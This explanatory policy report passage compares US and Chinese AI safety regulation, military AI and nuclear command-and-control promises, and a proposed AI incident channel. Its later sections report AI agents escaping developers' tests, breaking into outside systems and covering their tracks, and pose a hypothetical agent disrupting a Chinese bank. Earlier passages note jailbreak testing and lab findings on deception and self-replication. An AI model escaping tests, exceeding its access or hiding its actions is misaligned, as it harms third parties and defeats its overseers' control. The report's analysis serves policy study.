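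4. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which can run its own tests before passing the file to the national regulator.
5. After the launch it monitors the service, and it repeats the safety assessment when it makes an important change to the model.

China had completed 748 national generative AI filings by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Local regulators had registered another 435 applications. These numbers support Sheehan's view that mandatory testing did not dramatically slow Chinese companies, although they don't show how strict the tests were.

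The tests check for 31 listed risks. The list in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, an English text of the 2024 rules, begins with breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the political system, followed by discrimination, commercial offences and violations of personal rights. The last two risks are inaccurate and unreliable answers in services where mistakes have serious consequences, such as medical advice. None of the 31 is specifically about weapons.

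The current standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, judged that an earlier draft was mainly meant to stop models from producing content the Communist Party dislikes, ranging from pornography and bullying to criticism of the party's monopoly on power. In the introduction to its English translation of the final version, *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET notes that this version gives much more detail on good practice, such as keeping personal information out of training data. CSET also doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

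### Labels, companions and agents

Chinese regulators now regulate more than political content. Since September 2025, companies have had to attach hidden labels to AI-generated files, and visible ones where the public might be misled. Online platforms must check uploads for the labels.

In December 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Under the draft, companies would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and have a human take over when a user threatened suicide. By July 2026, Sheehan counted strict rules for companion chatbots as part of the Chinese system, but described the safeguards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, as still "emerging".

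Chinese rules have covered extreme risks less consistently. The technical document of February 2024 mentioned that people might use AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues noted that the next draft dropped the passage about weapons. In September 2024, the same standards committee published a broader safety framework that covered both weapons and loss of control, and a second edition a year later gave them more space. Chinese regulators clearly know about these dangers, but the frameworks are guidance, and the tests a company has to pass before launch are still mostly about content.

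### Voluntary in Washington, compulsory in three states

The two governments differ less than their official plans of July 2025 suggest. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*, the United States promised in its plan to cut "onerous regulation" and win a race, while China called for coordinated rules under the United Nations. But a year later, the Trump administration was deciding when companies could release their best models.

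Formal US policy is still voluntary. In June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order on frontier models that Yuyuan Tantian later criticised as too weak. It tells security agencies to develop a secret test of cyber abilities, and the head of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Under a voluntary arrangement that applies only to covered models, developers give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing.

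The threshold is based only on cyber abilities, so a model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking could fall below it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, partly fills this gap through voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release. CAISI's priorities include biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

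On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made them unavailable to the public. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The administration approved a general release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that after the action against Anthropic, no company could treat such a request as optional. The article is hostile to Trump throughout, though it concedes that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main point is convincing because OpenAI said publicly that it had planned an open launch and changed the plan when the government asked.

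Nobody outside the process can properly compare the US voluntary framework for testing AI models with China's system. The administration finished the framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that it was still unpublished on 13 October and outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

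The compulsory American rules come from the states. California's law has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois passed a third in July 2026. According to KPMG (2026), all three require developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Biden's order used the same threshold for requiring companies to notify the federal government, a requirement Trump later cancelled.

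The United States and China have moved further apart on outside audits since 2024. Siddiqui and colleagues had found that American documents favoured them, while Chinese ones treated an outside tester as an option for companies that could not do the testing themselves. Illinois has since gone further than any other state by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply, a first in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

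In other respects the state laws are modest. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds that the most demanding state bills failed and the ones that became law were close to existing industry practice. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The federal government wants a single national law to replace the state ones, so a Chinese official studying California's rules cannot be sure how long they will last.

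### A chatbot that helps with a pathogen

Suppose a large developer is about to release a chatbot that can be persuaded to give a user workable advice on making a dangerous virus. The table compares each side's published rules, using California's law as the example for US states.

| | China | US federal government | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before release** | The company tests the model's answers and must complete a filing before offering it to the public | The company may let CAISI test for biological risks; the June order's threshold counts only cyber abilities | The company publishes its safety procedures and a summary of its own assessment of catastrophic risks; no official approves the model |
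| **A user gets the advice, but nobody is hurt** | The company must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities | No published duty to report | Probably no duty to report |
| **Someone uses the advice in an attack** | The same duties, alongside police and public-health law | No published duty to report, but the government can restrict the model, as it did with Mythos | A report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

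China is stricter than California about near misses. Its 2023 rules require a provider to act as soon as it discovers illegal content, and instructions for a biological weapon would almost certainly qualify. California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires actual harm. It makes an exception for a model that deceives its own developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, but this doesn't cover a chatbot that simply answers a dangerous question. A Californian company could therefore discover and fix such a fault without telling the government.

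A model can pass China's pre-release test even if it answers 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. That 5 percent failure rate may be tolerable for rude jokes, but it is less reassuring for dangerous requests. If a model let through 5 percent of attempts to get help with a pathogen, and each attempt had the same independent chance, somebody who tried 20 wordings would have about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. A regulator worried about weapons would also want to know what the model can do once its safeguards have failed.

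California's law addresses this danger more directly. It names expert-level help with biological weapons as a catastrophic risk and requires large developers to explain how they assess it. But it lets them choose the test, so a company with a poor test can comply by describing it accurately.

Neither system deals well with models that people can download. The Chinese standard applies to services for the public inside China, where a company can block keywords and suspend a user's account. Someone abroad who downloads the same model avoids those controls and can often remove its trained refusals. Because Chinese companies give away many of their best models, China's filing system protects Americans from those models much less than it protects people in China. American officials could reasonably raise this gap first in a session on testing.

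### Do Chinese developers test for extreme risks?

In 2024, the two countries mostly did not see the same risks or write similar rules. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese companies' white papers cited American tests for dangerous capabilities, and that the developer Baichuan published some safety results. But they found no Chinese company that reported its own tests for dangerous capabilities. Chinese documents did mention models that copy themselves or escape human control, though much less often than American documents did.

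The best evidence of change comes from the Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institute. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier risks, written with Concordia AI, and a report applying it to recent models from both countries. The researchers tested for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, and AI systems that replicate themselves. For each danger they set a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" that no model should cross. The biological tests included finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, which comes closer to measuring how much a model could help someone make a weapon than checking its answers for banned words does.

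No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. On biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models were already in the yellow zone, and they called for more detailed study. A laboratory writing only for show would probably have reported more comfortable results. Singer reported Jack Clark's remark that the results resembled Anthropic's, which also lends them some credibility, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has no obvious reason to flatter them.

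It is much harder to show that companies use such tests to decide whether to release a model. Seventeen Chinese developers promised in December 2024 to test their models for safety, and Zhipu AI had joined an international pledge in Seoul that May. But only some of the leading Chinese developers publish safety results with their models, and those results do not necessarily cover extreme risks.

Chinese safeguards have done worse in outside tests. In September 2025, CAISI tried a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's refusals, on several DeepSeek models. Even the most secure of them complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. DeepSeek has released newer models since. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American AI, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

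China has researchers who can test for extreme risks, and at least one state-backed laboratory does so seriously. There is no public evidence that a Chinese company has delayed a model because it failed such a test, or that regulators would require a delay. American companies have published more, but no American government required an outsider to check what the largest companies published until Illinois passed its law.

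### What regulators could usefully compare

The two governments would gain most from discussing which dangerous capabilities to test for and how bad a result has to be before a developer stops. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that governments discuss both questions, along with keeping the most capable models away from terrorists and criminals. The Chinese would hear how Americans measure uplift, and the Americans whether the red and yellow lines have any effect outside the laboratory in Shanghai. The two sides would have to decide separately how much of the tests themselves to reveal.

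Chinese regulators have more to teach about running a registry. They have handled hundreds of filings and had to decide when a change to a model requires a new assessment. American regulators will face the same problem wherever a law covers models that developers update every few weeks. In return, Chinese regulators could ask how the auditors in Illinois will check companies' safety work, since they rely heavily on companies to test themselves in China.

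California's law on companion chatbots is already similar to rules drafted in China. The law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a plan for users who talk about suicide and to remind children every three hours to take a break. The Chinese draft set its reminder at two hours. Officials could share evidence on whether the reminders work without revealing anything of military value.

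Labels for AI-generated content would also be a good subject for an exchange. Engineers could agree on a common format for the hidden label, so that platforms in each country could recognise fakes made in the other. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that the industry group behind the main Western format bring in Chinese companies. But China's rules also require providers to keep records of anyone who asks for content without a visible label. Americans could share the format but should leave out the record-keeping, because it would help the police trace anonymous critics.

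The Americans have their own problem in any such exchange, because their framework is secret and the binding laws belong to states that the federal delegation does not represent. Chinese officials can present a published standard. In an essay that 财新网 published after the Shenzhen summit, Gilad Abiri argues that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before release, since incident reports come only after something has gone wrong. He adds that an idea blocking this step has become US policy. The Trump administration could at least describe how it decided to hold back GPT-5.6 and then release it.

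American free-speech law rules out agreement on political content. The First Amendment stops the government from making a private company's chatbot respect the ruling party's views, and it protects much speech that Chinese regulators would call harmful or false. The risk of political interference is greater if Washington approves models before release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration with that power could extract concessions from companies, including over what their models say. If American officials agreed with China on a list of "unsafe" content, a future president could use it to justify such demands.

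The delegations could divide up the Chinese list of 31 risks, comparing tests for inaccurate medical advice or threats to users' health and leaving out the group on socialist values. Persuasion is harder to classify because the two countries' concerns sound alike but may cover different things. American developers have worried that a model might manipulate people on a large scale, while Chinese regulators have long watched for algorithms that can mobilise the public. A Chinese test for dangerous persuasion could count a model as unsafe because it helped someone organise a protest. The two sides should leave persuasion off the agenda unless they can agree to limit the subject to fraud and other crimes that both countries punish.

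## Keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons and military force

The United States and China have reached two understandings on AI limits, both about armed force. The Lima understanding covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Shenzhen one, which only Bessent has described, covers military decisions that use AI. Armed force seems easier to agree on than chatbot rules, because neither government wants a machine to start a war. But each promise is only a sentence or two long, and a government could keep both while using AI in ways that make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

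### From the first sensor to the launch

Nuclear command and control means the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a government authorises, launches or holds back nuclear weapons. The American system is the best documented. If another country seemed to have fired missiles at the United States, it would work roughly like this:

1. **Sensing.** Infrared satellites pick up the heat of the rocket engines within a minute or so. Ground radars see the missiles several minutes later, once they rise above the horizon.
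2. **Warning.** Computers compare the signals with known patterns and alert the crews on duty.
3. **Assessment.** Officers judge whether the attack is real. They check whether different kinds of sensor agree and whether there is any reason to expect an attack.
4. **Advice to the leader.** Commanders brief the president on a conference call and set out the possible responses.
5. **Authorisation.** The president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, chooses a response and confirms it with a personal code.
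6. **Launch.** Crews check that the order is genuine and fire. Nobody can call the missiles back.

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between China and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take less than 15 minutes. After the first three steps, the president may have under ten minutes left.

Chinese leaders used to face less time pressure. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so it planned to absorb an attack and retaliate later. The Pentagon says China is now building the satellites and radars it would need to fire back before incoming missiles land. If the Pentagon is right, Chinese leaders will depend more on warning software and have less time to question it.

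AI could be used at every step. The last column of the table is an interpretation of the Lima wording, since neither government has published one.

| Step | What AI could do | Does the Lima promise apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Separate the heat of a missile from sunlight or fires | No |
| Warning | Decide which signals set off an alarm | No |
| Assessment | Estimate the chance that an attack is real, or predict the enemy's intentions | No |
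| Advice to the leader | Summarise the evidence and rank the responses | Unclear: a human decides, but perhaps from options that software chose |
| Authorisation | Order the use of nuclear weapons | Yes: a human must decide |
| Launch | Check and pass on the order, or plan the missiles' routes | Partly: software may carry out a human's order but may not start a launch itself |

The two presidents in Lima mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had gone further, promising to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. That includes the warning, assessment and advice that inform a decision, and the launch that carries it out.

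What counts as a human decision is also unclear. In the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make sure it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Once someone switched it on, the system looked for signs of nuclear explosions and checked whether headquarters still answered. If headquarters did not answer, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a bunker. The Lima wording does not rule out a similar system without the crew, because a government could claim that a human made the decision by switching the system on.

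### Why most alarms would be false

Warning software matters even when a human makes the final decision. Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate system would raise mostly false alarms. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

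A president would want to know the left-hand side, the probability that an attack is under way given that the alarm has gone off.

**Illustration: an accurate warning system (all numbers invented)**

Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. The system detects 99 percent of attacks, and it raises a false alarm on one quiet day in 1,000, which is about once every three years. Over a million days, the average results would be:

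| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 0.99 days | 0.01 days |
| **No attack** | 1,000 days | 998,999 days |

The probability that an alarm is real is 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1,000), or about one in 1,000. If engineers cut false alarms by 90 percent, 99 alarms in 100 would still be false.

A second sensor helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a radar is as accurate as the satellites and its errors are independent of theirs, an alarm from both raises the probability of a real attack to about 50 percent. But if both systems use AI trained on similar data, the same odd signal may trigger a false alarm in both. If the radar repeated half of the satellites' false alarms, only about 1 in 500 double alarms would be real.

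How likely an attack seemed before the alarm sounded matters just as much. Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, officers put the chance of an attack that day at one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. A single alarm from the original system would then mean a 50 percent chance of a real attack, even though the sensors were no better and only the officers' estimate of the enemy's intentions had changed.

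Armed forces would like AI to help with that estimate because it can read far more intelligence than any human staff. But if a model exaggerated the danger, a false alarm that officers would normally dismiss could look like an even chance of war. If the president then ordered a launch, it would still be consistent with what Biden and Xi agreed, because a human would have made the decision.

Past false alarms had mundane causes. In November 1979, American screens showed a Soviet attack that was really a training scenario. The following June, a faulty computer chip produced false reports of incoming missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought the Americans would never start a war with only five missiles. He was informally applying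 the formula by weighing the alarm against how unlikely such an attack was.

### Short deadlines and trust in machines

Other operators have trusted the computer when they should have doubted it. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it is more dangerous when people have little time to check. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British jet and an American one after the system mistook them for missiles, killing three airmen. A human was in control when the British jet was shot down, but the crew had about a minute to decide and hardly any independent information.

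The same could happen to a president who had eight minutes and a screen showing a 97 percent probability of attack. The figure would look precise, but nobody could have tested it properly, because there has never been a large nuclear missile attack. Developers would have to train and test the software on simulations and other kinds of launches.

AI might also make mistakes less likely. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would help commanders make decisions but must never decide for them. A good model might have recognised the sunlight in 1983. Faster analysis could give a president a few more minutes, perhaps enough to wait for radar to confirm what the satellites detected. But military planners could instead use the time saved to launch earlier. The benefit therefore depends on the procedures for using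 the software. A ban on all AI in warning systems would give up useful tools, and neither military is likely to abandon them.

### How Biden and Xi reached the Lima understanding

Experts and officials had discussed the idea well before the two presidents adopted it. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the Geneva session, reported that American and Chinese experts had already agreed in unofficial talks that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same promise as the United States, Britain and France. China did not publicly do so that summer.

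Biden and Xi announced their understanding on 16 November 2024. The White House wrote that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's account, in a passage about cooperation on AI, contained the same commitment in nearly the same words. The White House added that the two leaders wanted militaries to develop AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", a phrase too vague to rule out any particular weapon.

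The understanding has no definition of "human control", and it does not apply to conventional weapons or to Russia.

China accepted it while refusing to discuss nuclear weapons more widely. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the two countries last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and that China declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. China's older objection is that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In 2024 China had about 600 warheads, while the United States had roughly 3,700 in its military stockpile.

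Neither government has explained why China made an exception, but it probably did so because the Lima promise required it to reveal nothing and give up no weapons. Arms control talks would have covered China's nuclear build-up and led to questions about how many weapons it has and where it keeps them. A country with a small arsenal has good reason to hide that information, since an enemy could use it to plan a first strike. The promise also applied equally to both countries, and the governments could present it as cooperation on AI. It probably also suited the Communist Party, which insists on commanding the armed forces itself, because a machine that could order a nuclear launch would take power away from Xi.

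On the morning of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese would agree to stop building nuclear weapons but would ask, "will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" He said this was hard for him to do. A promise about AI required no comparable concession from him.

### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

In his television interview of 20 November, Bessent described the second understanding in three slightly different ways, as AsiaOne quoted him:

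- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", where SI is short for "super intelligence";
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version applies to every military decision, even minor ones such as whether a drone should turn left, while the other two apply only to major decisions. The last could require a human only at the launch and let software choose every target after that. Bessent also spoke of humans being "involved", which is weaker than "human control", the term used in Lima, because an officer who presses a button at every computer prompt is involved but controls very little.

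China has not confirmed any of these versions. Its official account of the meeting, which the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone reproduced in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), includes one sentence on AI from Xi, in which he repeats his usual line about human control. Stan reported that Xi had already used this line at the White House in September, so it is poor evidence of a new agreement in November. According to the Chinese account, Trump named "super intelligence", along with farm products and energy, as a field for more cooperation. The account names four Chinese officials who attended, none of whom was a military officer.

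Trump and Xi had another chance to put something in writing that day, when they met President Vladimir Putin of Russia. The three leaders issued a short declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They did not mention AI, although one more sentence could have extended the Lima promise to Russia.

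No agreed text of the military understanding appears to be public. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent may well have described the presidents' conversation accurately, but China could deny agreeing to his wording without contradicting anything it has published.

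### What counts as a "major military action"?

Launching a nuclear missile or invading an island is obviously a major military action. The wording is harder to apply to weapons that already use a good deal of automation.

**Autonomous drones.** Suppose a commander sends 500 drones to an area and lets them find and attack anything that looks like an enemy vehicle. The attack seems to comply with Bessent's last version because a human launched it, but it may break his first because the drones choose the targets. If the commander sends them out one at a time, no single strike is major, even if together they destroy an army. American policy already allows much of this. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a human to approve each target.

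**Missile defence.** The American and Chinese navies both have guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, because a sailor who had to approve each shot would often be too late. A sensible agreement would let humans switch on such weapons in advance and limit what the weapons may shoot at. Switching them on in advance becomes riskier as the defences grow. An interceptor meant to destroy a long-range missile soon after launch would have only a few minutes to work. If its software mistook a Chinese satellite launch for an attack, it could shoot down the rocket over or near China. Beijing might see this failure of an American defensive weapon as the first shot in a war.

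**Cyber operations.** A cyberattack may have no clear moment of launch. An officer could approve a plan to break into one military network, and an AI agent could then spread to others that nobody had intended to attack. One of those networks might carry both ordinary military messages and nuclear orders. The attacked government would not know whether the agent had reached that network by accident. Bessent's wording leaves open whether breaking into a network counts as a major action if nothing has stopped working yet.

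"Major" could refer to the number of people killed, the type of weapon, the target or the risk of escalation. The risk of escalation probably matters most, but it is the hardest to judge in advance. It would be easier to name particular actions, such as attacks on early-warning satellites or nuclear command networks, and to require a senior human to approve each one.

### How the two countries have voted and signed

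Neither the United States nor China has consistently supported international rules on military AI. At a summit in The Hague in February 2023, both endorsed a general call for responsible military use of AI. Later that year, the United States issued its own political declaration on military AI. More than 50 countries have joined it, but China has not. An early draft of the declaration repeated the promise of human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version dropped it.

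At the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed blueprint that included human control of nuclear weapons, but China did not. Two months later Xi accepted a narrower version of the same idea in Lima, so his government probably objected to the rest of the blueprint or to its origin among American allies. When the summit moved to Spain in February 2026, neither the United States nor China signed the final declaration.

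Washington has also changed its votes at the United Nations. It supported the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, while China abstained, but voted against a similar resolution in 2025. That year the General Assembly also passed a resolution asking nuclear-armed states to keep humans in charge of nuclear command and control. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, but China did not. The United States had promised much the same thing in 2022, so its vote makes more sense as a refusal to let the General Assembly set rules for nuclear powers than as opposition to human control.

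China's support for limits on autonomous weapons is narrower than it sounds. In 2018 it said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But it defined these as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they start and that can learn beyond what their makers expected, so the ban would not cover almost any weapon with an off switch.

Other countries want more. In the latest show of support in the UN General Assembly, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But separate UN talks on these weapons ended in November with a plan for more talks and no firm commitment, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

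This record suggests that a broad treaty between the United States and China is unlikely. It also gives some support to narrow bilateral promises, because Xi accepted a commitment in Lima to human control of nuclear weapons that his government had declined to sign in Seoul. Each government seems more willing to limit itself when it negotiates the wording with one rival than when it joins a text drafted by many countries.

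### Is a free promise worth anything?

Sceptics can argue that the United States gained nothing from the Lima promise because both governments would have kept humans in control of nuclear weapons anyway. American presidents had no plan to hand nuclear decisions to a computer, and in December 2024 Congress made it national policy that AI must not weaken the rule that humans carry out the president's nuclear orders. Xi has even less reason to give up any of his authority to software.

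This is mostly right about the present, but the temptation to automate could grow. If AI made mobile missiles and submarines much easier to find, a government with a small arsenal might fear that a surprise attack could destroy its weapons, or kill its leaders, before anyone could respond. Automatic retaliation would then look more attractive, especially to China, whose arsenal is smaller. Promises like Xi's are easier to get while neither side wants to break them. Chinese officials who opposed an automatic system could point to his promise, and a government that built one in secret would risk embarrassment if others found out.

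Supporters also argue that a simple promise can lead to detailed ones, and the history of the sentence about nuclear war gives them some support. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and two years later they signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated the sentence in January 2022, but the Arms Control Association notes that Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine followed shortly afterwards. Reagan and Gorbachev already had negotiators working on missiles when they issued their statement, whereas no comparable negotiation followed the 2022 one.

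By that standard, the Lima agreement has produced little so far. In two years, neither government has announced a definition of human control or a meeting to work one out. The Shenzhen understanding is broader, but only the Americans have described it, whereas both governments agreed to the sentence from Lima. Renshaw and Hunnicutt quoted Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, as saying of the three-way declaration, "We need much more than rhetoric," and the same is true of the promises on AI.

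These promises were still worth making, because the United States gave up almost nothing to make them and they restrict no weapon it wanted. But they might lead officials to think the problem is solved, even though they leave out the parts of the system where AI is most likely to cause a mistake.

### What the next agreement could contain

Trump and Xi could begin by repeating the Lima sentence in their own names, since neither has publicly done so together with the other. Their officials could then fill in the missing steps. A useful agreement would contain most of the following:

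- **A human check on warnings.** No alarm would go to a leader as a confirmed attack until trained officers had reviewed it and a sensor of a different kind had agreed. Advisers would tell the leader which parts of the assessment came from AI.
- **A definition of human control.** The person who decides must have the authority to say no, some information that does not come from the AI system, and enough time to use it.
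- **No automatic retaliation.** Switching on a system in advance would not count as a human decision to launch.
- **Limits on cyber operations.** Neither country would let AI agents operate inside the other's nuclear command networks. Each would require a senior official to approve any cyber operation that might reach them by accident.
- **Tests under bad conditions.** Each country would test its warning software with faulty sensors, unfamiliar signals and deliberate deception. Officials could compare the kinds of tests they run without disclosing the results or the software.

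The rule on testing draws on Brookings' roadmap, which urged the two governments to develop shared expectations about how rigorously they test military AI before using it. The governments would also need a shared vocabulary. By early 2024, the experts in the unofficial talks had begun comparing their governments' definitions of terms such as "autonomy" and "human-machine interaction", and officials could take over that work.

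Some of these promises would be very hard to check, because inspectors cannot count software the way they count missiles. Officials should also expect resistance to the promise about cyber operations, because American and Chinese planners may each want the option of disrupting the other country's nuclear forces in a war. Officials could settle the human check on warnings first. It protects each country from its own mistakes, so it is worth keeping even if the other side cheats.

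The new three-way dialogue on nuclear risks, which would include Russia, is the natural place to start. Xi's statement for the Shenzhen meeting did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts to their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association, a small sign that China may be more flexible than before. Chinese and American officials have also met quietly this year to discuss American allegations that China has resumed nuclear testing. But the leaders set no date for the new dialogue, and another arms sale to Taiwan could end it, as happened with the last one. If the nuclear talks stall, the two governments could keep discussing the AI rules through the military crisis communications they agreed on in September.

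Whichever forum they use, the delegations need officers who know how warning centres work, such as people from US Strategic Command and China's Rocket Force. Bessent and He Lifeng, who have led the AI talks so far, would not be on duty in those centres during an alarm.

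## Warning each other about AI incidents

Most AI accidents would begin in a company's test or a customer's account, far from a military warning centre. In September 2026, the two governments agreed on an incident channel for such cases.

Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report. He made the proposal on 20 September, after meeting He Lifeng at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that he presented it as a means of communication rather than a treaty. The idea was at least two years old. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, had suggested such a mechanism three weeks after the Geneva session.

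Beijing accepted within the week, but the two governments have described the channel differently. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech in New York in November that either country should be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models. The Chinese announcement, as reported in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), has one sentence on a channel for "AI-related incidents", with no mention of how serious they must be or whose models are involved.

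In late November, the public still did not know which incidents the warning channel would cover, who would answer an alert, or what a government should do after one. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview after Shenzhen did not mention the channel. There is no public evidence that anyone could use it yet.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly got out of their developers' tests and into other people's systems, which gave Washington a new reason to want a warning channel with China.

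*U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) recounts that OpenAI agents took over a disused German software wiki that spring and posted on it about 18,000 times. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients, EconoTimes reported. Nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in and then covered their tracks, according to Khalid.

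None of the organisations named in these cases was Chinese, probably by luck, since no government chose the targets. If the Australian service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have found an American intruder in a government network and had to guess who sent it.

Khalid also describes a case in which an incident channel would not have helped. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it suspected of working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude to automate spying on about 30 organisations. Because Claude is an American model, under Bessent's wording Washington would have had to alert the government that may have ordered the attack.

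### A bank failure, hour by hour

Suppose that an American company's agent escapes from a test and disrupts a large Chinese bank. All the details below are invented.

| Hour | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At 2 p.m. on a Friday in San Francisco, the agent gets out of the test. Nobody notices. | It is 6 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing. The agent enters the bank's network. |
| 3 | The test still looks normal. | Card payments begin to fail in several provinces. The bank suspects a software fault. |
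| 4 | Staff realise that the agent has escaped and shut it down. They do not know where it has been. | Queues form at cash machines. |
| 6 | The company's engineers and lawyers go through the records. | The bank's engineers find signs of an intruder and trace it to American servers. They call the security services. |
| 7 | The company learns that it has damaged a Chinese bank and phones Washington, where it is midnight. | Officials call an emergency meeting. |
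| 8 | A duty officer sends a warning through the channel. | The meeting begins. |
| 12 | The company explains how to find anything the agent left behind. | The bank starts to restore payments. |

The warning comes too late to save Saturday morning's payments, but it could stop a banking failure from turning into a conflict between governments. Without it, the officials who meet at hour 8 know only that somebody using American servers has crippled a bank. They might cut financial links with the United States or let Chinese hackers retaliate against an American bank. The engineers also learn from the warning that the agent is no longer running and that other banks should check their systems.

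The American duty officer has reasons to hesitate. Sending the message means admitting that an American company did the damage, so China may demand compensation. The message also shows what the company's model can do, and the follow-up may reveal a weakness in the bank's software that American spies would rather keep secret. If Washington already knew about the bank's trouble from spying on Chinese networks, too detailed a message could expose the spying.

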